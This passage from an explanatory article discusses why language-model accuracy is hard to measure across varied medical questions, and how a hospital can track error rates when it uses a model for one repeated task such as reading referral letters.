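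Grouping similar cases is also harder. A hospital can sort X-rays by scanner, but a user's question might count as arithmetic, medicine or reading a chart, and the model may have a different success rate for each. Broad categories are somewhat informative, since Gemini 4 Carbon was much more consistent on math than on pictures. But models often failed just one of the four questions in a group, even though Kelly and colleagues wrote all four to require the same skill. A group that looks uniform to people may therefore mix questions a model reliably gets right with questions it reliably gets wrong.

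A hospital can avoid some of these difficulties if it uses a language model for one repeated task, such as finding the diagnosis in a referral letter. Staff can agree on what counts as a right answer, check a sample of letters and record the error rate for each type of letter. They would need to repeat the check when the developer updates the model. A doctor who asks a chatbot a different question each time has no such record, and often has to check the answers individually.
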